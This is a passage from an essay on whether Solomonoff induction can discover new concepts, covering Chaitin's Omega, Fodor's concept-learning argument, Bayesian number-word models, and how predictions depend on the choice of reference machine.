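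A defender can reply that we only ever see a finite record of the box's answers, and that every finite record is computable because a program can print it. This is true but seems to dodge the problem, because a program that just prints past answers doesn't help predict the next one.

The reply is much better than it sounds in the case where we number all programs and ask the box about the first 2^20 of them, about a million, in order. Suppose exactly 400,000 of these halt. A program that contains this number can run them all in parallel until 400,000 have halted. The rest never will, so it then has every answer. The number takes about 20 bits, and the entire record of answers can be described in about 30 bits plus some fixed instructions. The loss bound limits the inductor's total loss over the million answers to the length of that description, so it would predict nearly all of them correctly.

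A questioner can prevent this by asking about Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin flips halts, for a machine whose programs mark their own ends. The questioner first asks the box about a program that runs all the others and halts once the combined probability of those that have halted exceeds 1/2. The answer shows whether Ω is greater than 1/2. If it is, the next question uses 3/4, and if not, 1/4, and so on. Each answer gives one more binary digit of Ω, and Gregory Chaitin proved that no program can compress these digits by more than a fixed amount. The inductor therefore loses about one bit per answer on this record, as if it were guessing.

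But believing the alien doesn't let a person predict these answers either. If they have a computable way of forecasting them, it is already in the mixture, so it can't beat the inductor by more than a fixed number of bits. The inductor can also use the box's answers once they are in the data, because a program in the mixture can read them and predict something else, such as whether a computer in the next room will ever stop.

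The inductor can't give any weight to the claim the alien actually made, which is that the box will be right about *every* program. As we ask about all programs in order, the probability of a perfect record under M keeps shrinking toward zero. A known theorem implies that if this probability stayed above some positive number forever, the sequence of answers would be computable, and it isn't. Someone who gives the alien's claim one chance in a trillion is therefore giving it more weight than the inductor can, although the difference doesn't help them make better forecasts by any method they could carry out.

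So Dai is right that some hypotheses lie outside the space, but the reply about finite records shows that leaving them out makes predictions only slightly worse. One commenter suggested that if such a box existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. An inductor with the box built into its reference machine could then give the alien's claim a positive weight. But people would have to make that change from outside, and deciding to make it would be a discovery in sense (a) that the original inductor couldn't make.

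The inductor can still use the *idea* of a halting box. Turing's proof is a finite text, and mathematicians have written many more about what such a box could and couldn't do. A program can derive those theorems from axioms, so an inductor that read the literature could learn to predict the next line of a proof without giving any weight to the hypothesis that a real box will always answer correctly.

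### Computability as an assumption

The philosopher Colin Howson gives a more general reason to expect exclusions like this. David Hume had argued that any attempt to justify induction must already assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect. As Sterkenburg reports, Howson argues that a Bayesian makes this assumption by choosing which hypotheses get a positive prior probability. On his view, that choice must exclude some possibilities, because no prior can cover everything that could be true.

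"The data come from a computable process" is an assumption of this kind. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, but far more infinite sequences of bits, so most sequences have no program that prints them. The assumption can still hold for such sequences, because it is about the process and not the particular sequence it produces. A fair coin almost certainly produces an uncomputable sequence, but "each toss has probability one half" is a very short law, and the inductor easily learns it.

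We could defend the assumption by claiming that physics is computable. Sterkenburg thinks this claim is hard to evaluate, and the halting box illustrates one reason. Some computable process would fit the box's record no matter how many questions it answered correctly, so the record alone could never refute the assumption. Physicists might still doubt the assumption if their best theory of how the box worked were uncomputable.

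Howson's point is correct, but it isn't enough to support Kaye's argument. Every universal language involves the same assumption, so choosing a different language doesn't avoid it. But the assumption doesn't exclude the law of reflection or any other concept that a program can apply.

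## Can any learner acquire a concept that its basic vocabulary lacks?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't give anyone, human or machine, a concept they couldn't already express. If he was right, the complaint that a Solomonoff inductor can't get beyond its description language applies equally to the scientists critics compare it with.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor introduced the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and was still revising it in *LOT 2* (2008). Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reconstruct it in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* using a standard psychology experiment. Participants look at shapes of different colors and sizes, some of which the experimenter labels "dax". After enough examples, they work out that a dax is anything small or red. But they already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or", so it isn't obvious that they have learned a new one.

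In general terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against examples.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only out of concepts it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis must express the content of the concept that the learner is trying to learn.
4. So the learner could already express that content before confirming the hypothesis.
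5. So learning never increases what a learner can express.

Testing hypotheses can't give a learner a new concept that isn't made of other concepts, because if the learner lacks that concept, none of its available hypotheses can express it. Fodor accepted that people might get such a concept from a drug or a blow to the head, but he didn't count that as learning, because the evidence wouldn't support what they ended up with.

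This argument becomes the objection to Solomonoff induction if "programs" replaces "hypotheses" and "primitives" replaces "concepts it already has". Data change the weights of the programs but never add a program to the mixture. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the same is true of any Bayesian learner, and that neural networks are similar. Training changes the strengths of a network's connections, but the network's structure determines in advance which functions those changes can produce.

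Popper's scientists also form and test hypotheses when they guess and then criticize their guesses. A critical rationalist who uses this argument against Solomonoff induction therefore has to explain how people can guess something they couldn't already express.

### Being able to express a concept and having it

Fodor's conclusion about expressive power doesn't show that nobody learns concepts. Someone who has the concepts "small", "red" and "or" may never have combined them into "small or red". In 1975 Fodor was unclear about whether combining them counts as learning a concept.

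In 1981 Fodor added the empirical premise that most concepts expressed by a single word aren't made of simpler concepts. Philosophers and linguists had tried to define ordinary words and had mostly failed, except for terms introduced with a definition, like "prime number". Prototypes didn't help either, because a typical brown thing and a typical cow don't combine into a typical brown cow. If the concept "carburetor" isn't made of simpler concepts, nobody can learn it by combining them. It must then be innate in some sense, with experience only triggering it, though Fodor admitted, "I am not convinced myself."

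Fodor's 2008 version of the argument doesn't need that premise. He argues that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular". Testing a hypothesis about that concept requires thinking of things in that way, so nobody can learn even an obviously composite concept by testing hypotheses.

This version is weaker than it looks because it shows only that the learner has the concept by the time the test begins. The learner may have formed it just before then. Rule and Piantadosi report Deigan's version of this reply, which is about learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner has no reliable way of considering a hypothesis until it happens to generate that hypothesis and gives it a label.

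Fodor could answer that generating a hypothesis at random isn't learning, since the evidence hasn't played any part yet. He may be right about the word "learning", but the learner still ends up with a concept it didn't have before and evidence that the concept is useful, which is most of what people mean by discovering one.

The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing possessing a concept from manifesting it. As Rule and Piantadosi read him, we innately possess every concept we could build from our primitives, and experience only makes some of them manifest. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) replied that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Even people who think almost nothing is innate would agree that newborns have the potential to develop every concept they later develop.

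Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring possession in bits instead. Let T(c) be the information needed to specify a concept c, for example its Kolmogorov complexity, and let R(c) be the information that a particular learner still has to get from outside in order to pick c out. The degree of possession is

T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate at 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book, but the typist has to supply nearly all of those bits. If the program has 19 unlabeled buttons, one for each chapter, the user only has to supply the order in which to press them, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of about 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, which is the natural logarithm of the number of orders, not the base-2 logarithm.) All three programs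 can display the same texts, but they differ in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain, from almost none in the ordinary word processor to almost all in the one with chapter buttons.

The same measure applies to a Solomonoff inductor. Suppose a concept's program is 500 bits long and starts with a weight of 2^-500. Picking it out takes 500 bits. If the data raise its share of the mixture to one half, picking it out takes one bit, so the inductor has gained 499 bits. On this measure, a concept can be expressible from the start and still come almost entirely from the data.

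However, Deigan's reply works only for a person or a computer search, because the ideal inductor never starts considering a hypothesis it had not considered before.

### Concepts made of things that aren't concepts

In his 1981 premise, Fodor also assumes that any parts of a concept are concepts too. Rule and Piantadosi think this is the mistake. A computer stores a letter as a pattern of bits, and the bits aren't letters themselves. Similarly, the concept "carburetor" might be a pattern of simple computations, none of which has a name in English.

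The computations can be very simple. A language called combinatory logic has only two primitives, S and K, with these rules:

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

K takes two inputs and returns the first. We can use it as "true", if we think of "true" as an instruction to choose the first of two options. "False" then has to choose the second, and S K does this:

S K x y → K y (x y) → y.

We can also define "not p" as p (S K) K. If p is K, this returns S K, and if p is S K, it returns K. So "false" and "not" behave correctly although neither is a primitive. The language is universal, so the same method extends to any computation.

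A program that Piantadosi published in 2021 finds structures like these automatically. Given some facts about how a set of symbols should combine, it searches for combinations of primitives that behave the same way. Rule and Piantadosi say it has handled domains including counting, hierarchies and quantification ("all", "some").

Fodor would have objected that behaving correctly inside a system isn't enough. He thought that a concept means "dog" because of its causal connection to dogs, and he argued against defining concepts by the roles they play. This is a serious objection to a theory of meaning, but it matters less for an inductor, whose programs only have to predict the next bit.

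Rule and Piantadosi also argue that Fodor considered the wrong kind of mind, one with unlimited memory and weak primitives. People have very limited memory and, they argue, universal primitives. Someone who can combine at most five symbols at a time can't directly build a concept that takes six primitives. But if they first build two groups of three and name each group, the concept takes only two symbols. Naming the groups has increased what they can express. Programs that build libraries of components also use this. The Solomonoff inductor has no memory limit, so naming can make its programs shorter but can't bring new ones within its reach.

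### How children learn what "four" means

Carey thinks people can do more than recombine the concepts they already have. Carey (2004) argued that learning sometimes creates representational resources more powerful than the ones it started with, a process she calls bootstrapping.

Her main example is counting. Many young children can recite "one, two, three, four, five, six" without knowing what the words mean. A child at the "two-knower" stage hands over two toys when asked for two, but grabs a handful when asked for three or more. Over roughly a year, children learn "one", then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". At about three and a half, they suddenly understand how counting gives the meaning of all the other number words they can recite.

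On Carey's account, the memorized list is a placeholder structure whose words have little meaning yet. The child connects the first few words with mental models of small sets, such as {X} for "one" and {X, X} for "two". She then notices that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one object to the set, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list.

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, objected that the last step presupposes what it should explain. The meanings of "one", "two" and "three" are also consistent with a system that starts over after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. They argued that to extend the pattern correctly, the child must already have something with the structure of the natural numbers. Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replied that they were mistaken about what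 counts as a precursor of a concept.

It is also not certain that children have to learn the small numbers first. *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* describes bilingual children who could count correctly in both languages even though they had connected the small number words to quantities differently in each. The results aren't conclusive, but they fit the view that counting begins as a separate routine, which children only later connect with adding one.

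### A learner with fifteen primitives

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned the dispute into a working model. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. They can use fifteen primitives:

- three tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
- four operations on sets: union, intersection, removing one set from another, and selecting a single member
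- the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- three operations on the memorized list of words: go to the next word, go to the previous word, and check whether two words are the same
- recursion, which lets a program run itself on another set

"Add one to a number" isn't among them. The program for counting is:

*If the set has one member, return "one". Otherwise, remove a member, find the word for what is left, and return the next word.*

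Given three ducks, it removes one and then another, reaches a single duck, and gets "one". It then moves two words along the list to "three".

The prior favors short programs that reuse the same parts, and it penalizes recursion separately. At the main setting, the penalty divides a recursive program's prior weight by about 72 billion, as if the program were 36 bits longer. Piantadosi and colleagues took number-word frequencies from transcripts of English speech around children aged 20 to 40 months, but they simulated the pairing of words with sets. In the main run, the simulated speaker used the correct word 75% of the time and otherwise chose at random from ten words, including the correct one, so the correct word came up 77.5% of the time overall.

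A program can also leave a set undefined, in which case it gives each of the ten words a probability of 10%. A program that predicts the wrong word does worse, because it gives only 2.5% to the word that the speaker most likely uses. The model therefore favors programs that leave large sets undefined until it has enough data.

As the data accumulated, the most probable program at first covered only the word "one", then "one" and "two", then the first three number words. The model then switched to counting, which covered all ten words at once. By 200 examples, the three most probable programs in Piantadosi and colleagues' table all counted correctly.

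We can roughly explain the timing of the switch. When a set has four or more objects, the counting program gives the correct word a probability of 77.5%, while the three-word program gives it 10%. Allowing for the speaker's mistakes, each such example favors counting by about 1.8 bits on average. If the two programs are otherwise about equally probable, roughly 20 of these examples make up for the 36-bit penalty. Such examples are rare in speech to children, so the model spends a long time learning the small numbers before it switches to counting for all the number words at once.

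To test whether they had built in the natural numbers, Piantadosi and colleagues labeled the sets with a system that starts over after five. The model learned that system instead, although the search needed some help to find such a complicated program. With labels for singular and plural, it learned to distinguish one object from several.

### What the model was given

In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (2013), Rips and colleagues accepted that the model reorganizes its procedures in roughly the way children do. But they denied that it bootstraps in Carey's sense, because it only recombines a preselected set of primitives and confirms the results statistically. They said this fits better with Fodor's claim that learning doesn't increase expressive power.

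They are right about that. Piantadosi and colleagues, who had said much the same, explain novelty by saying that old pieces can interact in completely new ways. The counting program had a positive prior weight before the first example, so the model didn't reach a hypothesis outside its original space.

It is harder to say whether the primitives already include counting. The model is given the order of the number words and a way to move along the list, and Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't learn to count without them. But it isn't given the connection between moving one word along and having one more object, which children at the earlier stages lack.

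Rips and colleagues also objected that children don't count the way the model does, and that what the model learns is consistent with the integers stopping at ten or looping back to one. Piantadosi and colleagues had left open how a child learns that the next word is always a new one. They repeat an anecdote about a child who insisted that after "million and ninety-nine" you go back to zero.

The choice of primitives also affects the stages. The test for two objects is redundant, since a program can remove one object and check whether one is left. Yet without the tests for two and three objects, the switch to counting comes earlier, because the programs for the intermediate stages become longer. Adding a primitive for systems that loop would change the model's predictions substantially. *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* (Riley, Savelson and Singh, 2023) tested different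 combinations of primitives and word frequencies, and found that the model reached the natural numbers through the stages seen in children only under very restricted combinations. This weakens the model as an account of how children learn to count, but the model still shows that a learner can build a counting procedure from parts that don't include one.

### When somebody thinks of a new theory

Scientists often have to consider a theory that nobody had thought of before, which is difficult for ordinary Bayesians to handle. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, and they call adding new possibilities to those already under consideration *awareness growth*.

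Suppose an astronomer in 1900 wants to explain why Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. She gives 60% to an unseen planet, 30% to a small correction to Newton's law, and 10% to "something else". In 1915, Einstein explains the orbit with general relativity. She can use Bayes' rule to move probability between the hypotheses on her list when new data arrive, but general relativity wasn't on her list, and she already had the data. She could move some of the 10% to general relativity, but the rule doesn't determine how much. She also can't calculate how well "something else" predicted the orbit, because it made no definite prediction. Keeping the other two hypotheses at 2 to 1 may be wrong too, since the new theory might give her more reason to doubt one than the other.

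None of this happens to a Solomonoff inductor. If a program that calculates orbits using general relativity takes 5,000 bits, the inductor has given it a weight of at least 2^-5000 from the start. It doesn't matter whether the data came before or after somebody thought of the theory, because the program was already predicting them.

The astronomer can use part of this solution. When somebody presents a new theory, she can give it the weight it would have had if it had been on her list all along, then update on all the old data. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the Newtonian program takes 4,000 bits plus 1,500 bits to correct its errors, while the program based on general relativity takes 5,000 bits and needs no corrections. The new theory is then ahead by 500 bits, which gives it odds of 2^500 to 1. This method determines how much probability a new theory should get compared with the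 old ones.

She can't learn from it how much weight to reserve for theories that nobody has found yet. She would need the total weight of all the undiscovered programs that fit the data. No program can compute that total, because adding it to the weight of the programs she has found would give M(x), which is incomputable.

A computer that approximates Solomonoff induction has the same problem. Suppose it has been running programs for a year and hasn't reached the one for general relativity. Its estimate gives that program no weight. When the search reaches it, the program gains weight and the predictions may change sharply, even though no new data have arrived. This is also awareness growth, even though ideal Solomonoff induction has a complete list of programs from the start.

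Solomonoff induction solves the problem of weighing a new theory, at least relative to a reference machine, but it skips the problem of finding one because its prior includes every computable theory from the start. The number-word model has the same gap. Piantadosi and colleagues found good programs by running a random search for a million steps, and they say the search isn't necessarily meant as a theory of how children find theirs. Neither the model nor the universal prior explains how a person comes up with a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity.

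## How much do predictions depend on the choice of reference machine?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If the program for general relativity takes 5,000 bits on one machine and 5,400 on another, its starting weight is 2^400 times larger on the first. Defenders of Solomonoff induction correctly cite a theorem that limits how much prediction error such differences can add over a long run of data, but the theorem doesn't determine what the inductor will predict next from the data we have.

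### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, it can run an interpreter for V, a string of bits that makes U treat everything after it just as V would. Suppose this interpreter is c bits long. If p is V's shortest program for a string x, then the interpreter followed by p is a program for x on U. There may be a shorter one, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

V can also run an interpreter for U, of length c′, which gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c′. So the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same limit applies to strings of any length.

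A similar argument works for the universal prior. If we feed coin flips to U, there is a chance of 2^-c that the first c flips spell out the interpreter. After that, U prints whatever V would have printed. Therefore

M_U(x) ≥ 2^-c · M_V(x).

Dominance also applies here, because U's mixture includes V's entire prior as one member. On any data, an inductor that uses U loses at most c bits more in total than one that uses V.

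### A machine built for grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that evidence alone doesn't determine predictions. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every green emerald anyone has examined is also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the emeralds people first examine after that date.

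Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler to define depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose people had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before the date and green things otherwise. They would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

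Solomonoff induction measures simplicity by counting bits, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this does not settle which pattern we should expect to continue, because the count depends on the machine. Write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and suppose the first ten are green. In Python, printing zeros forever takes two short lines, while printing ten zeros and then ones takes a counter and a test. This difference depends on Python's primitives, and Neth points out that on a "gruesome" universal machine, zeros followed by ones are simpler than zeros throughout.

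We can build a gruesome machine, G, out of an ordinary one, U:

- If a program starts with 1, G prints ten zeros and then ones forever.
- If a program starts with 0, G runs the remaining bits as U would.

G is universal because it can run any of U's programs with one extra bit. Suppose that on U, "zeros forever" takes 12 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 30. The constant sequence then gets 2^18, or about 260,000, times as much weight as the switching one. On G, the constant sequence takes 13 bits and the switching one takes 1, so the switching one gets 4,096 times as much weight. After the same ten green emeralds, an inductor using U assigns a probability close to 1 to the next being green, while an inductor using G assigns a probability close to 1 to it being blue.

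Rathmanner and Hutter accept the general point. For any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this a "philosophical nuisance", because such a machine would have to contain prior knowledge of the string. (Whether anyone can exclude these machines without arguing in a circle is a separate problem.)

The grue problem can also arise from the data encoding. If a lab writes 0 for "grue" and 1 for "bleen", then emeralds that are always green produce zeros up to the date and ones afterwards. Even U then favors the grue hypothesis, because that hypothesis predicts a constant string. Neth mentions that predictions depend on the encoding, but sets the problem aside because the choice of machine causes trouble more directly.

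An ordinary machine also gives grue some probability. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n identical bits, the probability that the next bit differs is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. Since round numbers have short descriptions, a switch after 1,000,000 emeralds is more probable than one after 982,093. They think a little extra caution at simple numbers makes sense, and add that people seldom know exactly how many ravens or emeralds they have seen. Averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks in probability at simple numbers. But which numbers are simple also depends on the machine, and G's designer made a switch after ten the simplest hypothesis.

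### Choosing the machine before or after seeing the data

The invariance theorem and the gruesome machine are compatible because they make the choices in a different order:

- For any two machines, there is a number c such that their complexities differ by at most c on every string.
- For any string and any number c, there are two machines whose complexities for that string differ by more than c.

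Sterkenburg points out that the theorem's supposedly harmless constant can be as large as we like if we choose the machines after fixing the data. If we instead fix two machines and let the data grow, the constant becomes negligible compared with the length of the data. For example, a hundred bits spread over a million observations is 0.0001 bits per observation.

Predictions can also depend heavily on the reference machine. For any string x and any continuation y, we can build a machine that prints x and then y unless its program starts with twenty zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the program as U would. This machine is universal. After seeing x, an inductor that uses it gives y a probability of at least 1 − 2^-20, so all other outcomes together have a probability of less than one in a million.

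So anyone who has already seen the data can find a universal machine that supports the forecast they want. The critics are right that no finite record favors one continuation over another until somebody chooses a machine, but after that there is a fixed limit on how much worse the chosen machine can do than any given rival, as the defenders say.

### What 100 bits can and can't do

Suppose the interpreters between U and V take 100 bits in each direction. A hypothesis can then have up to 2^100 (about 10^30) times as much weight on one machine as on the other. Switching machines can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^200, since it might multiply one hypothesis's weight by 2^100 and divide the other's by 2^100. If each observation favors the better hypothesis by 2 to 1, it takes 200 observations to cancel a shift that large.

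The effect looks much smaller when stated as a limit on losses. Suppose the source is deterministic and its shortest program on V is k bits long. On U, the interpreter followed by that program takes k + 100 bits. By the loss bound for mixtures, the inductor that uses U loses at most k + 100 bits in total, so it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most k + 100 times. If k is 500, this happens at most 600 times in an endless sequence with U, and at most 500 times with V.

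Even huge odds in favor of a wrong program can lead to only a few wrong predictions, because a single wrong bit eliminates a deterministic program, whatever its weight. In the extreme case of G, the one-bit program is eliminated if the eleventh emerald is green. The remaining programs are U's programs with a 0 in front. Each has half the weight it has on U, so the ratios between weights are the same, and G and U give identical predictions from then on. Over the whole sequence of green emeralds, the inductor that uses G loses exactly one bit more than the one that uses U.

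A designer who wants more failures has to pay for them. Consider a machine H that counts the zeros at the start of its program:

- If there are j zeros before the first 1, and j is less than 100, H prints 10 + j zeros and then ones forever.
- If the program starts with 100 zeros, H runs the rest as U would.

After ten green emeralds, the inductor that uses H gives at least one half probability to the next being blue. The eleventh is green, which eliminates the program for a switch after ten, but the program for a switch after eleven now has at least half of the remaining weight. The same thing happens for 100 emeralds in a row. After 110 green emeralds, the inductor predicts just as it would on U. A reference machine can therefore produce the full extra 100 in the bound, so that term isn't only a weakness of the proof.

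In the mirror experiment, a program that computes the right arm of the V from the left arm saves about 5.6 bits per picture. With interpreters of 100 bits each way, changing the machine can shift the odds between this program and its rival by at most 200 bits, which delays the point at which it overtakes the rival by at most 36 pictures. The lab took 1,000 pictures, so the choice between these two machines would probably not affect what the inductor ends up with. If the lab had taken only 20, the choice could easily have affected the result. If the interpreters took 10,000 bits each, the delay could be about 3,600 pictures, more than the lab has.

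The choice of machine therefore affects how much data it takes before using a concept shortens the total description. No choice of universal machine can put a concept permanently out of the ideal inductor's reach. This supports those who argue that Solomonoff induction can discover new abstractions, but it doesn't help a learner who has only 20 pictures.

The failures can also come late. If we had built G to switch after a million zeros instead of ten, the inductor would predict a million emeralds very well and then be almost certain of the wrong color for the next one. One extra bit of loss is small over a long sequence, but that doesn't help someone who relied on the prediction for that emerald.

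### When different machines lead to the same predictions

Whichever universal machine an inductor uses, its predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the data. The predictions of any two inductors therefore converge with each other. Neth calls this the *convergence reply* to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary.

He supports it with a more general theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let p and p′ be two priors, neither of which rules out any finite string, and suppose p′ gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under p. Then, with probability 1 according to p, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as data come in. This includes events that depend on the entire future. Neth argues that the theorem applies in both directions because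 universal priors dominate each other.

Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. None of these sequences is computable, because both predictors learn to predict any computable sequence. A computable random process produces such a sequence with probability 0, since both predictors converge to the process's probabilities. The exceptions therefore matter little to anyone who already accepts that the data come from a computable process.

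The more serious limitation is that convergence is guaranteed only in the long run. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that eventual agreement gives Solomonoff induction a worthwhile kind of objectivity. But he points out that eventual agreement gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than blue, however many green ones we have seen.

### Long records and existing knowledge

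Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only when the sequence is "short". They agree that for a short sequence, we can choose a machine that predicts whichever continuation we want. As the sequence gets longer, they say, the prediction becomes independent of the machine.

This is true if we fix the machine first. But which sequences count as short depends on the machine. If G switches after a million zeros, then a million zeros is a short sequence for G. No length is long enough for every universal machine, so a defender can't say that a particular record is long enough without first fixing the machine.

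Their other, more useful reply is that in practice nobody examines emeralds without knowing anything else. We can put everything we already know, y, in front of the new data x and have the inductor predict the continuation of yx. If y contained all of science, every sequence would be long, and Rathmanner and Hutter expect that the choice of machine would then make little difference. They add that an ideal agent that had used the method since birth would do this automatically, because its sequence would already contain everything it had ever observed.

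(They also suggest another way of using y, which is to give it to the machine as an extra input and count only the bits needed in addition to it. This never makes a hypothesis more complex, because a program can ignore the extra input. They think it suits a partial theory that we already trust, while putting y in front suits earlier observations. In theory, the two methods are nearly equivalent.)

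Prefixed knowledge would help a lot with the emeralds. G's special program prints ten zeros and then ones, so the first few bits of an encyclopedia would rule it out. The encyclopedia would also describe many stones, leaves and feathers that didn't change color on any particular date. A program that predicts all this already contains something that functions as "green", and it would need extra code to make an exception for emeralds.

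A designer could still defeat this reply by building a machine with a short program for y followed by blue emeralds, but to do so deliberately, the designer would need to know y first. The reply therefore works well unless somebody chose the machine after seeing y to get a particular answer. Rathmanner and Hutter's own bound on future errors, given the data so far, still contains a constant that depends on the machine.

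The reply also weakens the case for discovery if y is a library, because people already discovered the concepts in it. An inductor that reads about angles of incidence and later uses them to predict a beam of light has learned the concept from its data, but Kaye could fairly say that people did the creative work. Defenders can avoid this objection by making y a long record of raw observations, such as years of film from many cameras, but they then have to rely on the inductor to find the concepts in the film.

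### Neth's dilemma

The convergence results apply to the ideal inductor, which nobody can run. Defenders usually answer this criticism by saying that we can approximate the inductor, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Solomonoff thought algorithmic probability could be a "gold standard" for induction even though it is incomputable.

Neth argues that this answer undermines the convergence reply. Suppose p is a computable approximation whose probabilities add up properly. By Putnam's diagonal argument, there is a computable sequence on which p never gives the true next bit a probability above one half. Each bit therefore at least halves the probability that p gives to the sequence so far, and p gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Another approximation, p′, also has such a sequence, but it may not be the same one. If p′ gives positive probability to the sequence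 that p rules out, the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem fails, and p and p′ need not converge.

The predictions of p and p′ can even move apart as both are updated on the same data. Neth uses a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart, which says that if p gives positive probability to an event that p′ rules out, then p also gives positive probability to the two *polarizing*, meaning that their largest disagreement about the probability of any event approaches 1, the maximum.

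In his own example of two such priors, one treats every bit as a fair coin toss and the other is certain that every bit is 0. On an endless row of zeros, the first gives even odds forever and the second is always right. Neither is a good approximation of Solomonoff induction, but the same thing can happen with more sensible ones. Suppose one approximation tries all of U's programs of up to 1,000 bits, another does the same for V, and each gives even odds if none of its programs fits the data. Suppose also that a sequence's shortest program is 950 bits long on U and 1,050 on V. If the time limits are generous enough, the approximation based on U learns the sequence, while the one based on V eventually has no programs left that fit the data and gives even odds from then on.

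Those 100 bits were a fixed, one-time disadvantage for the ideal inductors, whereas for the approximations they determine whether a hypothesis is available at all. If we let the approximations' limits grow with the data, the one based on V will reach the 1,050-bit program too. But as long as both approximations remain computable, each still has some sequence that it can't learn.

Even if everyone agreed on the reference machine U, they could approximate its prior in different ways, and those approximations might not converge either. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same possibilities. That would restore convergence, but everyone would then rule out some computable sequences before seeing any data, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

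So a defender can appeal to convergence, which holds for priors that nobody can compute, or to approximations, which are not guaranteed to converge. Neth concludes that a defender cannot combine these replies to show that Solomonoff induction is both objective and usable.

### What a defender can still answer

Neth considers one possible answer, that the ideal prior represents what an agent believes and the approximations are only tools for working it out. On this view, if two approximations disagree, at least one is inaccurate, just as two pocket calculators might round a number differently. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it's unclear what would make the uncomputable ideal prior the agent's own.

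Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison with chess suggests a way to avoid that question. A program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly. No computer can do this, but the idea still guided the design of programs like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The full search can be a useful standard whether or not anyone believes its results.

But chess has only one such standard, because any two complete searches of the same position must agree on whether White can force a win. Two universal priors can disagree about the next emerald. Sterkenburg adds that any prediction method people can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some universal machine and some limit on resources. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out none of these methods until someone specifies the machine.

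Approximations that aren't guaranteed to converge may still converge on the data we care about. If two approximations are both mixtures that include the process generating the data, both learn to predict it, so their predictions end up agreeing. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of the mixtures leaves out that process. This can happen, but it is as ordinary as two scientists disagreeing because one of them hasn't thought of the right theory.

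People who use different approximations, p and p′, can also address this problem by mixing them. Suppose one person gives two thirds of her weight to p and one third to p′, and another person does the reverse. Both mixtures are computable, and each gives every outcome at least half the probability the other does. Their total losses therefore never differ by more than one bit, and the condition for convergence now holds in both directions. Neither person has to know in advance which approximation is better.

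Both mixtures still give zero probability to some computable sequences, as Neth said they would have to, so this doesn't refute him. But it does show that people can easily repair the disagreement between any two particular approximations once they know about it.

Neth also acknowledges that his argument applies beyond Solomonoff induction. Any two Bayesians with computable priors need shared assumptions, beyond computability, to be sure of converging. This doesn't bother subjective Bayesians, who think that a prior expresses personal opinions and that honest people can disagree. So the dilemma is no reason to think that another computable method would discover more.

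Dependence on the reference machine counts against the claim that Solomonoff induction provides a universal starting point free of anyone's assumptions. In a system that people can run, the choice of machine can affect which patterns the system will ever find. Anyone defending the claim needs a reason to prefer some machines to others.

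## Is any reference machine less arbitrary than the others?

### The smallest universal machine

An obvious way to rule out machines built to favor blue emeralds is to require the reference machine to be as small as possible. A machine that prints one particular million-bit string whenever its program starts with 0 has to contain that string, so its description can't be short.

Universal machines can be very small. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes programs in the lambda calculus, a language in which everything is a function, as strings of bits. In the encoding, as given in Tromp's notes for the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, 00 creates a function, 01 applies a function to an input, and n ones followed by a 0 refer to the input of the nth enclosing function. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010. Tromp's self-interpreter, a program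 that runs other programs written in its own language, takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

But the size of a machine depends on the language people describe it in. Written in C, Tromp's machine takes 650 bytes, about 22 times as many. The programmer justine (2022) describes a 521-byte machine for the same language that takes only 21.25 bytes, or 170 bits, when written in its own code. (The 170 and the 232 may not be comparable, since the two programs may follow different conventions for input and output.)

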